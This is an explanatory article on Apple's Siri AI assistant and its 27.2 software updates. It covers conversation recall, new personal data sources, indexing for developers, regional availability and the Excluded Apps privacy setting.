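# The Siri AI changes in Apple's 27.2 software updates (October 2026)

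## What Siri AI is and what the 27.2 updates contained

Siri AI is a rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant Apple has shipped with the iPhone since 2011. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and released it on 14 September in iOS 27, the iPhone's operating system, and in the parallel releases of iPadOS for tablets, macOS for computers, watchOS for the Apple Watch and visionOS for the Vision Pro headset. Users can hold a conversation with it, have it search their messages, mail and photos, and ask it to do things inside apps. On 26 October Apple released the 27.2 updates, the first major revision of the new assistant. With these updates, Siri AI can draw on earlier conversations and more kinds of personal data, users can block its access to chosen apps, and it works in five languages besides English.

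Anyone who turns Siri AI off can still use the older assistant, Siri Classic. Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for its AI models and the features that depend on them, including Siri AI. Apple's lists of supported devices usually cover Apple Intelligence and Siri AI together.

### What Siri AI can do

Siri Classic mostly handles single commands, such as setting a timer, calling a contact or giving tomorrow's weather. Apple (2026) said in June that users of the new version can extend almost any answer into a longer exchange by asking follow-up questions.

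Those questions can be about information in the user's own apps, which Siri AI can search for answers. Apple calls this information personal context. Its examples are a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, a hotel confirmation number in an old email, and photos from a recent trip. iGeeksBlog's *macOS 27 Golden Gate is here* lists the searchable Mac apps as Mail, Messages, Notes, Reminders, Calendar, Photos and Files. The search uses an index that matches by meaning, so a request does not need to contain the exact words of the email being sought. Siri AI can search other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's system-wide search.

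Siri AI can also use whatever is on the screen when the user calls it up. In Apple's example, the user gets a text about a potluck, asks Siri for ideas on what to bring, and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Siri AI can carry out tasks inside apps for the user, which are called app actions. Apple's other examples include drafting an email, and editing and sharing a set of photos. Siri could already do some of this, as Apple's promise of "even more" app actions implies, so the change is a wider range of actions. For questions about the wider world, such as when and where to see the next solar eclipse, Siri AI finds current information on the web and composes an answer.

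A separate Siri app saves these conversations and syncs them through iCloud, Apple's online storage, so a user can start one on a Mac and continue it on a phone. At launch, users could reopen old conversations, but Siri AI could not use them to answer new questions until 27.2.

Apple's launch notes for the iPhone, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* reproduces in full, include two more of the assistant's features. A Siri mode in the Camera app answers questions about what is in front of the lens, such as the nutritional content of a plate of food. Write with Siri drafts or edits text almost anywhere the user can type. In Mail and Messages, it imitates the way the user normally writes to the recipient, for example by drafting short bullet points to a manager if that is what the user usually sends them.

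iPhone users can start Siri AI by saying "Hey Siri", pressing the side button or swiping down from the top of the screen. On the iPad and the Mac, Siri AI is part of Spotlight, and users can also control-click a file, an image or a piece of text and choose to ask about it. Vision Pro users look at a floating Siri figure and start talking.

Apple chose all of these examples, so they are a fair guide to what it intends but not evidence of how often the assistant succeeds.

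### How Siri AI handles a request

Siri AI relies on a family of models called Apple Foundation Models. Some run on the device, and others run on Apple's servers in a system called Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the device.

A component that Apple calls the system orchestrator coordinates the work. It uses the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of what is on the device, and the App Toolbox, which, judging by its name, holds the operations that apps offer. Apple says both work "entirely on device".

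In the earlier example of the hotel confirmation number, the orchestrator, according to Apple, finds the old email through the Spotlight index, and that search stays on the phone. A model then has to pick the number out of the message and put it into a sentence. Nothing needs to leave the phone if a model there can do this, but if the request goes to Private Cloud Compute, the relevant text presumably has to go with it. Apple's phrase about working on the device therefore covers the index and the toolbox, but not necessarily every step of every request.

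Apple also promises not to store the user's personal data when Private Cloud Compute handles a request, and says that neither it nor anyone else can access that data. It adds that outside experts can verify this at any time. The announcement gives no rule for which requests go to the servers. According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), the company's overview of its 8 June announcements, some Apple Intelligence features have daily usage limits because they depend on powerful server models, and most paid iCloud+ plans give more access. The only example Apple names there is image generation, and it does not state whether long conversations with Siri AI are limited too.

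What runs on the device also varies. Apple reserves its most advanced on-device model for newer hardware with plenty of memory:

- the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone 17 Pro Max
- iPads with an M4 chip or later, and Macs with an M3 or later, if they have at least 12 GB of memory
- the Vision Pro with an M5 chip

These lists date from June and cover only extra features. The larger model gives Siri a more expressive voice with adjustable pace, and on the phones, tablets and computers it also makes dictation more accurate. An iPhone 15 Pro runs Siri AI without these extras.

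Apple's June announcement credits the models to Apple alone and does not mention Google. However, Siri AI runs on a custom version of Gemini, Google's family of models, according to TechCabal's *Here are all the iPhones getting the iOS 27 update* (2026). Apple and Google announced the partnership on 12 January. TechInsights' *With macOS 27 Golden Gate, Apple completes its full transition* (2026) also traces Siri AI's foundation models to Google's. These accounts are consistent with Apple's if "Apple Foundation Models" is Apple's name for models based on Gemini, which seems the most likely reading. That reading doesn't settle how much Apple changed, or whether the smaller models on the phone are also based on Gemini, like the large ones on the servers.

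Where a model runs matters more for privacy than who first trained it. Apple promises that nobody can access data in Private Cloud Compute. If that is true, Google can't access it either, however much it contributed to the model.

### From announcement to update

Developers could test Siri AI from 8 June on every platform except the Apple Watch, which Apple left for a later test version. The public release followed on 14 September. That day, Pandey (2026) covered the iPhone version in *iOS 27 arrives with a smarter Siri and fixes you’ll actually notice*, and Mendes (2026) covered the Mac version in *macOS 27 Golden Gate now available, here is everything new*. Siri AI worked only in English, and Apple labelled it a beta. By then, Free Press Journal's *Siri AI Is Finally Here With iOS 27* had listed the five languages Apple planned to add next, starting in October.

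The first test version of iOS 27.2, which added new Siri AI languages, reached developers on 16 September, two days after the public launch. Christoffel (2026) reported the additions that day in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*. A release candidate, the build that Apple expects to ship unless testers find a fault, followed on 19 October. Apple released the finished updates for all its platforms a week later, according to Washenko (2026) in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*. Apple skipped version 27.1 on the Mac, according to the Japanese software blog ソフトアンテナ (2026) in *macOS Golden Gate 27.2公開。Siri AIの強化と言語対応拡大が中心の大型アップデート*.

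Two days is too short to add languages to an assistant, so Apple was working on at least that part of 27.2 before the public had Siri AI. The update looks more like a planned follow-up than a response to six weeks of use.

### Devices, languages and regions

Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any model from the iPhone 16 onward, and Apple kept that list in its notes for iOS 27.2. On iPad, it requires an iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip or any iPad with an M1 or later. It also runs on Macs with an M1 or later, the MacBook Neo and the Vision Pro.

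It is less clear which Apple Watches support Siri AI. The watch must always be near a supported iPhone, and the Apple Watch Ultra 2 or later and the Apple Watch SE 3 both qualify. For the main line of watches, the Siri AI announcement lists Series 10 and later, while the WWDC26 overview, published the same day, lists Series 9 and later. The overview is probably more reliable, since it includes the MacBook Neo, which the announcement omits, and is right about watches in the European Union where the announcement is wrong, but this is weak evidence that the Series 9 is supported.

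The 27.2 updates added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to Siri AI, which already supported English, Mendes (2026) reported on the day of release in *macOS 27.2 Golden Gate now available, here's everything new*. Apple Intelligence as a whole supports more languages. Apple's June list had sixteen entries, including German, Italian, Dutch and both written forms of Chinese, so a user may well have other Apple Intelligence features in their language but not Siri AI.

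In the European Union, Siri AI is available on Macs and the Vision Pro. Apple's notice *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) excludes the iPhone and iPad, as well as the Apple Watch, which depends on a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Apple's main announcement of the same day lists the watch among the devices that would work in the EU. This is almost certainly an error, because the notice gives a technical reason for excluding the watch and the WWDC26 overview matches the notice.

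The 27.2 updates left this arrangement in place. ソフトアンテナ's *iOS 27.2配信開始 Siri AIが日本語を含む新言語に対応* (2026) reproduces the Japanese version of Apple's notes for the iPhone, which exclude the EU and mainland China. Apple's notes for the Mac exclude only mainland China. A Spanish speaker in Madrid can therefore use Siri AI in Spanish on a Mac but not on an iPhone, while one in Mexico City can use it on both. A Mac in the EU must be set to a supported language, and German is not one, so Siri AI does not work on a Mac there that is set to German. In *macOS Golden Gate 27.2 ist da*, van Genabith (2026) told German readers that most of what was new had little relevance for them.

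In June, Apple had no date for launching Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad in the EU. It blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. Apple says European regulators read the law as requiring it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data, and the power to control other apps, as soon as Siri AI launches in the EU. It says it proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI, and offered to phase it in over 18 months while Siri AI itself launched in the EU immediately. According to Apple, the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal. This is only Apple's side of the failed negotiation, but the security concern is real, because an assistant that can read messages and act in any app is a valuable target for attackers.

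For China, Apple has said only that it is working through regulatory requirements.

### The changes in 27.2

Apple's English notes for macOS 27.2 have five entries under the heading Siri AI. Siri AI can recall past conversations. It can also search more sources, including voicemails and photos attached to messages. A setting called Excluded Apps controls which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access. Write with Siri is in the new formatting bar in Mail. The last entry covers the five languages. Apple lists a closely related feature, Suggestions in Messages, under "Other". It offers actions that fit a conversation, such as adding a dinner to the calendar. The rest of the update has little to do with Siri and includes changes to shared photo albums, the Podcasts app and FaceTime.

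Apple writes separate notes for each operating system, and the iPhone notes also differ between languages. *iOS 27.2 Release Notes* (Levytam, 2026), in English, covers improvements to Siri AI and Suggestions in Messages. The Japanese notes mention neither recall nor Suggestions. They introduce Siri AI from the beginning, presumably because it was new to Japanese users, and the blog ソフトアンテナ describes the improvements in its own words instead. A feature's absence from one set of notes is therefore weak evidence that the device lacks it.

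Press reports supply some of the missing details. *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access* (Kasiya, 2026) covers the app setting on the iPhone, and *iOS 27.2 adds new Messages feature that’s already a favorite* (Christoffel, 2026) covers Suggestions on the iPhone. *Apple Releases watchOS 27.2 With Siri AI Improvements and Faster Responses* (Levytam, 2026) lists quicker replies, recall, broader personal context and the new languages. ソフトアンテナ covers the iPhone and iPad updates together, and is the only one of these reports to mention that users can now select and copy part of an answer.

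In the table, "notes" means Apple's release notes for that system include the change, and "reported" means press coverage attributes it to that system. A dash means only that none of these accounts confirms the change. The visionOS column probably omits some changes, since iClarified, Levytam's outlet, mentioned unspecified "Siri AI Updates" in its headline about that update.

| Change in 27.2 | iOS | iPadOS | macOS | watchOS | visionOS |
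|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of past conversations | reported | reported | notes | reported | – |
| More sources of personal context | reported | reported | notes | reported | – |
| Excluded Apps setting | reported | reported | notes | – | – |
| Write with Siri in Mail's formatting bar | – | – | notes | – | – |
| Five more languages | notes | reported | notes | reported | reported |
| Suggestions in Messages (under "Other") | notes | reported | notes | – | – |
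| Copying part of an answer | reported | reported | – | – | – |
| Faster replies | – | – | – | reported | – |

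## Recall of past conversations

With the 27.2 updates, Siri AI can use an earlier conversation with the user to answer a new question. Apple's example is asking again about restaurants that Siri AI recommended the previous week. MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Features* (2026) similarly describes the change as a way to ask Siri about something it told the user before.

Suppose a user asked last Tuesday for somewhere to eat near the office, and Siri AI suggested a few places. This week the user starts a new conversation and asks what those places were. The new conversation doesn't mention restaurants, so Siri AI has to work out that the question refers to an earlier conversation, find it and take the names from it. A new web search might return different restaurants.

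Voorhees (2026) points out in *Apple Releases iOS and iPadOS 27.2 with Apple Pencil Support* that the first public release could not recall past conversations. The Siri app already held them, however. While iOS 27 was still in testing, Intriago (2026) explained in *Siri App* that the app keeps a record of any request or conversation.

A user of iOS 27.0 who wanted the restaurant names could therefore open the Siri app, find Tuesday's conversation, and read them there or ask a follow-up question. But Siri AI couldn't draw on that conversation in a new one, even though it could already search the user's messages. For example, MacRumors' guide to the assistant includes a sample request for the film that the user's brother recommended last week. Siri AI could look for that in 27.0, but if Siri AI itself had recommended the film, the user had to find the recommendation in the Siri app.

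Voorhees reports that recall works only in English. If so, people who use Siri AI in one of the five languages added in 27.2 can reopen an old conversation but can't ask about it in a new one, which is roughly where English speakers were in September. Voorhees is probably right, because he states the restriction explicitly and it would explain why Apple's Japanese notes leave out recall. However, ソフトアンテナ describes the feature to its Japanese readers without mentioning a language limit. It is less clear how recall works for someone who uses Siri in two languages, such as whether a question in English can bring back a conversation held in Spanish.

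There is little evidence yet of how well recall works. Voorhees includes a screenshot of it and calls the feature great, especially for people who use Siri a lot, but he does not describe what he asked or what Siri AI answered. His account is therefore good evidence that the feature exists, but only weak evidence that it is reliable. He also expects to get more use from two other changes in the update, Apple Pencil support on the iPhone Duo and the reorganised queue in Podcasts. A useful test of recall would include awkward cases, such as two similar conversations about restaurants a week apart, or a question about a recommendation that Siri AI never made. In the second case, Siri AI should say that there was no such conversation, but language models are prone to inventing one.

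### What recall depends on

Siri AI can recall a conversation only if a record of it survives, and the Siri app keeps that record. With the older Siri, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything*, a user asked a question, got an answer and was done. The new app saves everything by default. If Intriago is right that it records any request, the history contains brief spoken questions as well as long typed exchanges, and recall may be able to use both.

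The iCloud syncing should also let a question on the phone bring back something from the Mac, although Apple presents the syncing as a way to continue conversations and announced it months before recall. Apple says that the app syncs the history "privately", but does not explain in its announcement what that means or say whether it holds a key that could unlock the synced conversations.

Apple has not published a technical account of recall, but it promises that Private Cloud Compute servers do not store personal data after handling a request. If Apple keeps that promise, anything Siri AI recalls must come from the user's devices or iCloud account. Most likely, the device searches the saved conversations, picks out the relevant passage and gives it to a model with the new question. When that model runs on a server, the device must send the old passage there too.

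The device may find the passage with the same meaning-based index it uses for mail and messages. That would help a user who asks about "that Thai place" when Siri AI had given only the restaurant's name. This is a guess based on the rest of the design, and Apple could equally have built a separate store for conversations.

### Keeping and deleting conversations

The Keep Conversations setting, which Tom's Guide found under Settings > Siri on the iPhone, controls how long the history lasts. The choices are 30 Days, 1 Year and Forever, which is the default. With either of the shorter periods, the phone automatically deletes conversations older than the limit. These details come from a test version of iOS 27, and Apple may have changed them since.

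Before Apple announced Siri AI, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that the company planned to offer options to delete chats automatically. MacRumors summarised his report in May. Gurman said the options were the first step in Apple's plan to use privacy to set its AI apart from its rivals'.

For now, the 1 Year and Forever settings have the same effect for almost everyone, because no conversation from the public release will be a year old until September 2027. The 30 Days setting already makes a difference. With it, Siri AI should still be able to recall restaurants it suggested last week, but not those it suggested two months ago.

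Tom's Guide advises against keeping every conversation. It argues that health questions, draft messages and idle curiosities add up to a detailed record of a person's habits, stored in the cloud for no good reason. That argument was stronger before 27.2, because recall now lets users benefit from old conversations without going back to read them. But recall also makes a long history easier to search, so someone else who gets hold of the unlocked phone could ask one question instead of scrolling through it.

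Users can also delete conversations by hand in the Siri app. The second beta of iOS 27 let them delete several at once rather than only one at a time, according to PhoneArena's *Siri AI is faster in iOS 27 beta 2*.

Siri AI should not be able to recall a deleted conversation, because it would have nothing left to search. The conversation should also disappear from the user's other devices, since they share one history, though a Mac that is switched off could keep its copy until it next connects. Both points are inferences from how the app stores conversations, as Apple's published descriptions of recall do not cover deletion.

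Even if deletion works this way, some of the content can remain elsewhere. If Siri AI added a recipe to Notes during a conversation, deleting the conversation would presumably not delete the note, so Siri AI could still find the recipe. Deletion also might not remove a copy that the user had agreed to share with Apple for training.

Recall can also copy information into a newer conversation, which expires later. Suppose a user with the 30 Days setting gets a restaurant recommendation on 1 November and asks about it again in a new conversation on 25 November. The original conversation expires around 1 December, but the new one, which also contains the restaurant's name, lasts until about 25 December. Someone who wants to remove a sensitive subject from the history would need to delete every conversation that mentions it, including those in which Siri AI only repeated it.

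### Retrieval or a lasting profile

An assistant can remember past conversations by searching old transcripts when a question requires it, or by extracting facts about the user, storing them separately and applying them to later answers without being asked. For example, if a user once mentioned being vegetarian, an assistant that only searches transcripts could find the remark when asked about it, while one that stores facts might leave steakhouses out of every restaurant list from then on.

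Apple has not said whether Siri AI retrieves past conversations, keeps a profile of the user, or does both. It probably uses retrieval, since the word "recall" and the restaurant example both suggest it, and neither Apple's example nor the press descriptions show Siri AI applying a stored preference unprompted. But it could still keep a profile. The difference matters most for deletion, because if Siri AI kept a separate note that the user is vegetarian, deleting the conversation might not delete the note.

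Apple has not described a switch that turns off only recall. Keep Conversations does not do this, since its shortest period is 30 days. A user who wants the assistant without recall can delete each conversation after finishing it, but this is tedious and also erases the history. Turning off Siri AI and going back to Siri Classic would presumably end recall too, but the user would lose the new assistant's other features.

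ChatGPT and Gemini, the assistants made by OpenAI and Google, had more elaborate memory systems by 2025. According to OpenAI's documentation that year, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories, which users could inspect and delete, and could also draw on past chats more generally. Users could turn each feature on or off separately. Deleting a chat did not delete memories saved from it, so users had to delete those separately. Google announced in August 2025 that Gemini would learn details and preferences from past chats and use them to tailor its answers. This feature was on by default, but users could turn it off. Both companies also offered temporary chats, which stayed out of the assistant's memory. OpenAI and Google may have changed these features since.

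By that standard, the recall Apple has described is modest and has fewer controls. This may be partly deliberate. Before the June announcement, *Apple's new Siri will have auto-deleting chats, report claims* relayed that Apple would put tighter limits on Siri's memory, and suggested that Siri might draw on old conversations less freely than some rivals. The same article correctly gave the three retention periods that later appeared in the test version, which makes its claim about memory somewhat more credible. The first release, which had no recall, was consistent with that claim. Apple has since relaxed that limit, but has not explained what other limits remain.

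## New sources of personal information

Version 27.2 let Siri AI recall its own conversations and search more of the information in the user's apps. TechRadar's *7 of the biggest iOS 27.2 upgrades* lists calendar event attendees as well as the voicemails and attached photos mentioned in Apple's release notes.

At launch, Siri AI could already search Apple's main apps. *Siri AI in iOS 27*, a MacRumors guide written during the summer beta, gives sample questions about the door code Sarah texted, the lease a landlord emailed last month, and the name of a restaurant where the user ate in February.

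| App | Searchable at launch | Added in 27.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | text messages | attached photos |
| Calendar | events | attendees |
| Phone | – | voicemails |
| Mail, Notes, Reminders, Photos, Files | their contents | – |

There may be other new sources, since TechRadar introduces its three examples with "including". Siri may also give better results from Safari's browsing history and Reading List, where users save pages for later, but TechRadar does not name Safari as a new source. Apple is still adding sources. According to *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026), the second test version of iOS 27.3, from mid-November, gives Siri access to Health data and to the full text of a web page in Safari.

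The 27.2 additions are most useful when the information exists nowhere else. For example, a friend might text the user a photo of the instructions on a garage keypad. The code is not in the text of any message, so if the user has not saved the photo, a search of message text and the photo library would not find the code.

Calendar attendees fill a similar gap. One of MacRumors' sample questions, written months before 27.2, is who the user had lunch with two Tuesdays ago. Siri AI could presumably answer that at launch if the event was called "Lunch with Ana" or if they had arranged it by text. If the event was called "Lunch" and Ana's name appeared only in the list of invitees, Siri AI should do better with 27.2.

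Siri AI probably searches a written transcript of each voicemail, since iPhones already produce one for many messages. If so, its answers may repeat the transcript's mistakes, such as "fifty" when the caller said "fifteen".

### How Siri AI answers a personal question

Most of the preparation happens before the user asks anything. Apple's recorded developer session *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* explains that apps describe their contents to the system as app entities. An app entity is a structured description of one item, such as an email, a photo or a calendar event. It contains the item's type, an identifier and the properties that matter, such as a title, a date or some text. The device adds these descriptions to its semantic index, the part of Spotlight that matches by meaning.

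Apple began preparing the Spotlight index before Siri AI reached the public. According to Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates*, iOS 26.6 optimised the index to prepare it for iOS 27.

Siri AI has to work out which items a question refers to. Apple demonstrates this with UnicornChat, a sample messaging app in which people chat with unicorns. One request is to show the messages with Flare, a unicorn, about movies. Siri has to find the entry for the particular contact called "Flare", a step Apple calls entity resolution. "About movies" is less specific, and the semantic index can match it to a message that mentions a film by its title.

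Systems of this kind usually use a model to turn each item into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They do the same with the question and pick the items whose lists are closest to the question's list. Spotlight probably works this way, although Apple described only the result in its session.

Next, a model receives the relevant items and writes the answer, either on the device or in Private Cloud Compute. To answer Apple's example question, "When and where is my next meeting?", Siri has to find the right event and give only its time and place.

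An answer can therefore go wrong in two places. The search may miss the right email, so the model either has nothing to work from or writes a fluent answer based on the wrong email. Or the search may find the right email but the model may misread it, for example by giving the date of the booking instead of the date of the flight. The surest way to check an answer is to open the original item.

Apple made these sessions for app developers, so they cover what an app must supply in much more detail than what Siri does with it. They do not specify how many items the model receives, or how Siri chooses between an old message and a newer one that contradicts it. If a friend texts "dinner at 7" and later "make it 8", both messages match a question about dinner, but only the second gives the correct time.

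It is also unclear how quickly the index reflects changes. A developer asked about this in a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas*, along with how many items an app can add before the system slows it down. A short delay would not matter for most questions, such as one about last month's lease, but it could keep Siri from finding a voicemail that arrived a minute ago.

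### How other companies' apps take part

A developer who wants Siri AI to search an app must describe the app's contents as app entities and match each kind of entity to an app schema, which is Apple's ready-made definition of a common thing such as a message, a contact or a document. The developer must also add the entities to the index and mark which properties Siri can search, such as the body of a message.

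In a second developer session, Apple (2026) tells developers to keep the index current by adding new items as they appear, updating entries when important details change, and removing entries when the user deletes something. If an app skips the last step, Siri AI could still find a note that the user has deleted. Developers can also keep an item out of the index with the hideInSpotlight setting, which Apple lists in its documentation. Users can block a whole app with the Excluded Apps setting.

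Some content does not suit an index because there is too much of it, it sits on a company's server, or it changes too often. Apple offers developers other routes for these cases:

- With a string query, Siri passes the user's words to the app, and the app does the searching. Apple says the app then loses the matching by meaning.
- With a structured query, Siri passes on an organised description of what the user wants. CosmoTunes, Apple's sample music app, indexes its playlists but uses this method to find individual songs.
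- With in-app search, Siri hands the search words to the app, which shows the results on its own search page. This works even if the app has indexed nothing.

The choice affects what users can ask, though an app could truthfully advertise that it works with Siri either way. If a messaging app indexes its messages, a question about movies can bring up a conversation about a particular film, but the same question may return nothing if the app relies on a string query and a simple word search.

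Apps can also report what the user does in them, which Apple calls an interaction donation. If someone often messages the same friend in UnicornChat, for instance, the app can report each message sent, and Siri may later infer that UnicornChat is the right app for that friend. The system keeps these reports in a temporary transcript, and Apple warns that the system may ignore apps that send too many.

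It is less clear whether Siri can use content that fits none of Apple's schemas. In the forum thread *IndexedEntity vs CoreSpotlight*, an Apple engineer told a developer with such content that it would appear in Spotlight searches but Siri could not access it. Another answer in the thread still recommended the newer indexing method, because it feeds the index that Siri AI reasons over. Cassinelli's *How To Register Relevant Content From Your App With the System* reproduces an Apple session that describes indexing in Spotlight as the primary way for Siri to retrieve an app's content, which could suggest that indexing is enough.

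The engineer is probably right about content without a schema. He or she was answering a question about that specific case, and Apple likewise says in the App Schemas session that an entity must conform to a schema for Siri to understand what it is. So an app with unusual content, such as a catalogue of campus buildings, may be fully searchable by hand but contribute nothing to Siri AI's answers.

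### An example that needs the new sources

In a hypothetical example, Maya asks Siri AI who was invited to Thursday's budget review and what Priya said about it in her voicemail. The calendar event has a title, a time and three invitees: Priya, Tom and Elena. In the voicemail, Priya says she will be ten minutes late and would like to discuss travel costs last.

Siri AI has to search for an event on Thursday that matches "budget review" and for that event's list of invitees. Before 27.2, it could probably have found the event but not the invitees' names, unless they also appeared in an email or a message.

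The other is the voicemail, for which Siri AI has to connect two records of the same person. A calendar invitation usually identifies Priya by her email address, while a voicemail comes from a phone number. Siri AI can easily connect the two if Maya has a contact card for Priya with both. If Priya called from a hotel, Siri AI would have to rely on the transcript, which may include her name or mention the budget review.

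The model then gets the event and the transcript, and might answer, "Priya, Tom and Elena were invited. Priya said she'll be ten minutes late and wants to leave travel costs until the end."

Siri AI could still make mistakes even with the right records. It could list Tom as attending when he was invited but declined. If the review takes place every Thursday, it could pick last week's event or an older voicemail about an earlier meeting. If Maya knows two people called Priya, it should ask which one she means, as Apple's second session describes Siri doing when someone asks to message a contact whose name resembles others.

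Apple says the semantic index lets Siri understand relationships between entities, which Maya's question requires. However, Apple's demonstration of such a search, for messages with Flare about movies, stays inside one app. To answer Maya's question, Siri must go from Calendar to voicemail, probably through Contacts, and it could fail to connect the information at each step.

### Tests of personal answers

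Only version 27.2 or later includes the new sources, so the software version matters in judging any test. A review's date does not always show which version was tested. *iOS 27.2 now available* (Miller, 2026) notes that the iPhone Duo shipped in October with its own version, 27.1, while 27.2 was still in testing. A review from October could therefore describe 27.0, 27.1 or 27.2.

In Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, based on a test version of iOS 27, Siri could find messages and updates about deliveries when the reviewer used Apple's Mail app, but not with Gmail, the reviewer's main email app. The most likely explanation is that the Gmail app did not supply its messages to the index in a form Siri could use. If so, the search itself may have worked well, but people who keep their email in another company's app would still get no answer. Engadget hoped that compatibility would improve, and an update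 to the Gmail app could fix the problem without any change to iOS.

A developer reported a similar failure on iOS 27, apparently also in a test version, in the forum thread *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*. The developer's app for Ohio State students had indexed campus buildings, accessible entrances and assignments, all of which appeared in typed Spotlight searches. But when asked about a building, Siri AI searched the web instead of using the app's information. According to the developer, an Apple engineer had said that indexing the items through Apple's framework should make them available to Siri.

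Someone replied in the thread that Spotlight treats indexed items as a searchable database, while Siri uses app content differently. Buildings and entrances may also have no matching schema. That would explain part of the failure, but a fault in the test version or in the app itself could have had the same effect.

Siri also handled some requests successfully. One reader commented under MacRumors' guide that they had asked Siri for the name of "that bloke I was just texting" and got the right answer. The informal wording made the request slightly harder, since Siri had to interpret "bloke" as a person and "just" as a reference to the latest conversation. But the request was still about as easy as a personal question gets, because it needed only one recent item from one of Apple's own apps. The same reader gave Siri and Gemini identical requests and judged them equally good overall, but found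 Siri better at using personal information. The reader didn't say how many questions they asked or how many errors they found.

Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was also positive after a month with the iOS 27 beta. A month of daily use is better evidence than a single question because failures have time to appear. But an overall verdict depends on the reviewer's hopes and which apps they use. Engadget's reviewer might have been happier with the same software after switching to Apple's Mail app.

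Together, these reports suggest that before 27.2 Siri AI could answer at least some simple questions about Apple's own apps and was much less reliable with other companies' apps. They are not enough to establish a success rate, and none measures how well Siri AI handles voicemails, attached photos or attendees.

Measuring that would require questions whose answers exist only in the new sources. If Priya had also emailed Maya about being late, Siri AI could answer correctly without using the voicemail, and the tester would credit the wrong feature. The simplest check is to put a fact in a single voicemail, wait for the phone to index it, and ask Siri AI about it. Asking the same question on a phone still running iOS 27.0 would show whether the update made the difference.

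## The Excluded Apps setting and other privacy controls

The Excluded Apps setting, which Apple added in 27.2, lets users keep Siri AI out of the apps they choose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had asked for such a setting in its Encrypt It Already campaign earlier in 2026, mainly to protect encrypted messages. The setting largely meets that request, but it covers only the user's own devices, and Apple still offers no way to use Siri AI without its servers.

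### Limiting access before 27.2

Four days after the public release, Klosowski (2026) told EFF's readers in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* that the new Siri was far more powerful than the old one but had deeper access to their data. It was also harder to avoid because Apple had merged Siri with Spotlight, so the downward swipe people used to find an app or a contact now opened Siri as well.

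Users had to change several settings to keep Siri AI out of a single app, or else turn it off entirely. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), from the privacy news site anoni.net, explains that they had to turn off a setting called Show Content in Search for each app. Neither users nor developers could block on-screen awareness for a single app. A user could keep the encrypted messenger Signal out of Siri's searches, but Siri could still read a Signal chat if the user opened Siri while the chat was on screen.

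Apple had also removed the setting that turned off every Apple Intelligence feature at once in iOS 26. In iOS 27, users have to turn the features off individually, according to a reader comment quoted in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026). The security researcher Will Dormann made the same complaint in a post the day after the release, and added that upgrading turned the features back on for people who had switched them off (Dormann, 2026). He found a choice between Siri AI and Siri Classic under Screen Time, Apple's tool for restricting what a device can do, but picking Siri Classic left the other AI settings on that page unchanged. He couldn't tell which combination involved less AI. Two people separately reported the missing switch, so that claim is fairly secure, but only Dormann reported that upgrading turned the features back on.

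### The concern about encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption allows only the devices of the people in a conversation to decrypt its messages, so the company that carries them cannot read them. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, point out that this does not guarantee what happens to a message after it reaches a phone. The phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and an assistant with access to the app or the screen can then read it.

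Suppose a user has an encrypted chat open and asks Siri AI what time a friend suggested meeting. If the request goes to Private Cloud Compute, the relevant part of the chat presumably goes with it. The friend chose an encrypted app and has no say in this. The user may not notice, because according to anoni.net, nothing on the screen shows where Siri AI handled the request.

Klosowski (2026) writes in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that one of EFF's main concerns about AI features on devices is that the contents of secure messaging apps may leave a device without the user's knowledge. The objection is to what the design allows, so it applies even if no one has misused a message.

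Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October, confirms part of this. It explains that Private Cloud Compute analyses a request to find the best way to respond, including whether the device can do the work. A request can therefore reach a server even when the phone produces the answer. The question "What time did she suggest?" contains none of the friend's words, which makes this less serious. But Apple does not say when the text that Siri AI finds must also be sent to the server.

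The problem is older than Siri AI. In a post written before iOS 27, EFF said that the text of WhatsApp messages dictated to the older Siri went to Apple's servers as well as to WhatsApp. Researchers had confirmed this, and Apple called it expected behaviour for apps that connected to Siri in that way. Apple gave stronger assurances about incoming messages, saying that the phone itself handled requests to read unread messages aloud and that on-device models summarised notifications.

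Siri AI blurs this distinction because a single request can now involve both. For example, a user can ask it to find a friend's message from last week and draft a reply, and the draft may depend on what the message says.

EFF proposed a permission for each app, like the one for location access. EFF wanted the setting to be easy to understand and to let users keep the operating system's AI out of an app, even if they lost some features.

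### How Excluded Apps works

Kasiya gives the steps for excluding an app on an iPhone:

1. Open the Settings app and tap Siri.
2. Tap Excluded Apps, then Add Apps.
3. Tap each app that Siri AI should not access, then tap the checkmark in the top-right corner.

To restore access, the user taps Edit on the same page, then the red circle beside the app, then Delete and the checkmark.

When a user excludes an app, Siri AI cannot use its content, and some features stop working. In EFF's first example, relayed by anoni.net, a user who excludes Messages can no longer have Siri AI read or reply to messages. In the second, a user excludes Signal and then calls up Siri with a chat open, and Siri AI can't pick out any information from the screen. Kasiya adds that excluding Mail may prevent Siri AI from drafting an email there, and excluding WhatsApp may prevent it from sending a text.

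These effects do not all have the same support:

| Effect of excluding an app | Basis |
|---|---|
| The user controls whether Siri, Search and suggestions can access the app | Apple's release notes |
| Siri cannot take actions in the app | Apple's privacy text |
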